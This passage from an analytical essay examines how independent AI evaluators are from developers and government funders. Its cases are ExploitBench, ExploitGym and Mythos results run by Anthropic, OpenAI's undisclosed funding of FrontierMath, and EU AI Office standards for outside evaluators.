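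The grading program leaves little room for this kind of interest to affect the scores, but it has more room to affect publicity. Brumley writes in the post that GPT-5.5 got past V8's sandbox on around 50% of the flaws. The June leaderboard shows it doing so on ten of 41, even with coaching and OpenAI's own scaffold. The discrepancy may be a simple mistake, but a buyer should take figures from the published results rather than from a company's marketing.

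Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine that ExploitBench was "the first independent benchmark" of what models can do with a vulnerability. That description fits the benchmark's design and grading but not the Mythos result, because Anthropic provided the access and computing and ran the model.

### Developers' staff among ExploitGym's authors

ExploitGym involves developers more deeply but discloses this. It identifies seven authors as employees of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and a first-page footnote explains what the companies did. Having three rivals involved offers some protection, since each has reason to object to rules that favour another. This does not protect Z.ai, whose GLM-5.1 was the only model tested from a company with no employee among the authors.

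The grading was also weaker for the two models that Anthropic ran itself, Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6. For the other models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, two AI judges examined the 313 runs in which an agent had captured a flag. They agreed on 294, and people decided the other 19. Anthropic's runs were judged only by its own model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The missing second judge is unlikely to have changed the ranking. If a second judge had disagreed equally often about Mythos's 226 captured flags, people would have had to review about 14 of them. Even if they had rejected all 14, Mythos would still have had 143 successes, compared with 120 for GPT-5.5. The effect of the extra instructions that Mythos received is harder to estimate, because nobody has published a run without them.

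Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote both the ExploitGym paper and Anthropic's post about Mythos's results. Someone who found them separately could mistake them for independent sources. A similar problem affects later analyses. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* credits ExploitBench and ExploitGym with making large gaps between models visible, and cites Anthropic's own analyses as further support. Anthropic ran Mythos in all three, so they are not three independent confirmations. The conclusion that Mythos was a big advance is still probably right, since CAISI's result also supports it.

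### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute of this kind involved Epoch AI, a non-profit that created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, when models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that its contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this until the day of the o3 announcement.

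An Epoch contractor complained on the discussion site LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Their non-disclosure agreements covered only the problems. According to the post, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the mathematicians believed that only Epoch would use their work.

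OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote in reply to the complaint *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that there was a verbal agreement not to use them for training. Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI so that it could verify the company's results, but the set was not ready when OpenAI announced its score. The Decoder reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but wrote that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the new set. Even a set of 50 problems would have been useful, because a true score of 25% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, enough to distinguish it from 2%.

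Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But it had paid for the test, held many of the answers, run the model and controlled when the public learned of its role. Outsiders had to trust a verbal promise. Epoch's non-profit status did not change that, and a university that signed the same contract would have been in the same position.

The secrecy was the easiest part to avoid. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have made transparency with its contributors a non-negotiable part of the agreement. Epoch AI promised in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It continued to work for OpenAI, which had already commissioned harder problems.

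### The case for accepting developers' help

Without developers' help, outsiders often could not test the most capable models. Schneier writes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic restricted Mythos to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other large vendors. If Lee and Brumley had refused any result they could not produce themselves, they would have had none for Mythos. The public would have relied more on Anthropic's own figures, such as the 181 usable attacks that Mythos built from flaws in the Firefox browser. A score that outsiders have designed, graded and partly verified is better evidence than those figures.

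Cost is another reason evaluators accept support from developers. METR, the non-profit evaluator, also uses free credits from a developer. Thieves who stole one of its access keys used credits worth about $600,000 in three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. That is more than twice the largest grant available under UK AISI's Challenge Fund. A rule against all support from developers would exclude many of the groups with the most experience of testing their models.

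This argument justifies accepting help, but not concealing it or giving the developer a veto over publication. It is also weaker for models that anyone can use. Three of the four Anthropic models in ExploitBench were already public, so Lee and Brumley could have checked part of Anthropic's work by repeating it. Thirty runs of Claude Opus 4.7, three on each of ten tasks, would have cost about $890 at the average price they report. Matching scores would have given readers more reason to trust the Mythos runs, which used the same set-up.

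### Independence from the government buyer

A group with no ties to developers may still depend on a government. The usual risk is that officials will decide which scores the public sees, rather than alter the scores themselves.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report on a biological test could help somebody make a weapon. A group can accept limits on publishing the tasks and detailed results while insisting on the right to disclose the contract. A group that can't reveal who is paying it is in the same position as Epoch before the o3 announcement. Outsiders can't judge the independence of CAISI's academic partners on its DeepSeek evaluation, for example, because they are unnamed.

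The choice of models can also mislead readers, even when every score is correct. CAISI's assessments of individual models in 2025 and 2026 focused on Chinese models and used American ones mainly for comparison. A university whose benchmark appears only in such reports could seem to endorse one country's argument. It can best protect itself by publishing its own results for models from several countries, all tested with the same settings. The original ExploitBench experiment did this with American and Chinese models from six developers, so readers did not have to rely on a government's selection.

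Dependence on one funder is harder to avoid. A professor with a permanent post can usually criticise a government funder without losing their salary. The engineer who maintains the benchmark is more likely to be on a contract that ends with the grant, and may be much more reluctant to report an embarrassing fault. A buyer should ask whose jobs depend on its money, as well as what share of the group's budget it provides. A second government customer reduces this dependence, and SecureBio may benefit in this way from working for both CAISI and the Commission. However, both customers may want the same findings kept private.

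Government money can also make a group more independent of developers. If a public grant pays for model usage, a developer has less influence over which models the group tests and how often. The group still needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, unless it is working for the AI Office, which can compel access.

### Standards for outside evaluators

The EU's code of practice for developers requires signatories to use qualified, independent outside evaluators in many cases, but the AI Office was still developing detailed requirements in mid-2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to an online AI Office workshop on the independence and qualifications that evaluators need when a developer engages them. The office provisionally scheduled the workshop for 15 July, but it is unclear what requirements have resulted from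 it.

The office chose workshop participants who had experience of high-quality evaluations, a record of influential work on AI governance, or both. A university group with a respected benchmark could meet the first criterion, but the final requirements for evaluators may be stricter than those for attending the workshop. The workshop did not cover the requirements for the AI Act's scientific panel or for experts whom the Commission appoints to test models under Article 92, so the same researcher may have to meet different standards for different roles.

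The code currently protects evaluators from retaliation but lets the developer choose the evaluator. Under the code, evaluators are also meant to get free access to models, so independence can't require them to refuse everything of value from a developer. A workable standard would probably have to allow credits and access but require the evaluator to disclose them and keep control of its conclusions.

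Evaluators' own rules are less complete. Epoch's promises cover funding and access to data but not who runs the tests, which was the problem with the ExploitBench preprint. Universities usually require staff to declare outside jobs, and journals ask for funding statements. Those declarations may not reach a government user, and they may omit free credits from a developer or its job offer to a doctoral student.

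A typical university group would probably meet a standard for expertise, at least in its own specialism. It could also meet strict disclosure rules with little effort, because most of the information is already in its emails and contracts. Financial independence is harder, since many groups need credits from the companies they test, and many of their students hope to work for those companies.

Security may be the greatest obstacle to independence. Thieves used METR's key for three weeks, even though METR specialises in evaluating advanced models. A university laboratory with a shared network and changing students could find it harder to protect access to an unreleased model. It may have to work on the developer's or the government's machines, which are more secure but give the host more control over the test.

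Evaluators should answer the six questions separately for each model, whatever standard the AI Office adopts. Lee and Brumley ran ExploitBench on GPT-5.5 themselves but received the Mythos results from Anthropic, so a single answer about who ran the benchmark would have been wrong for one of the two models.
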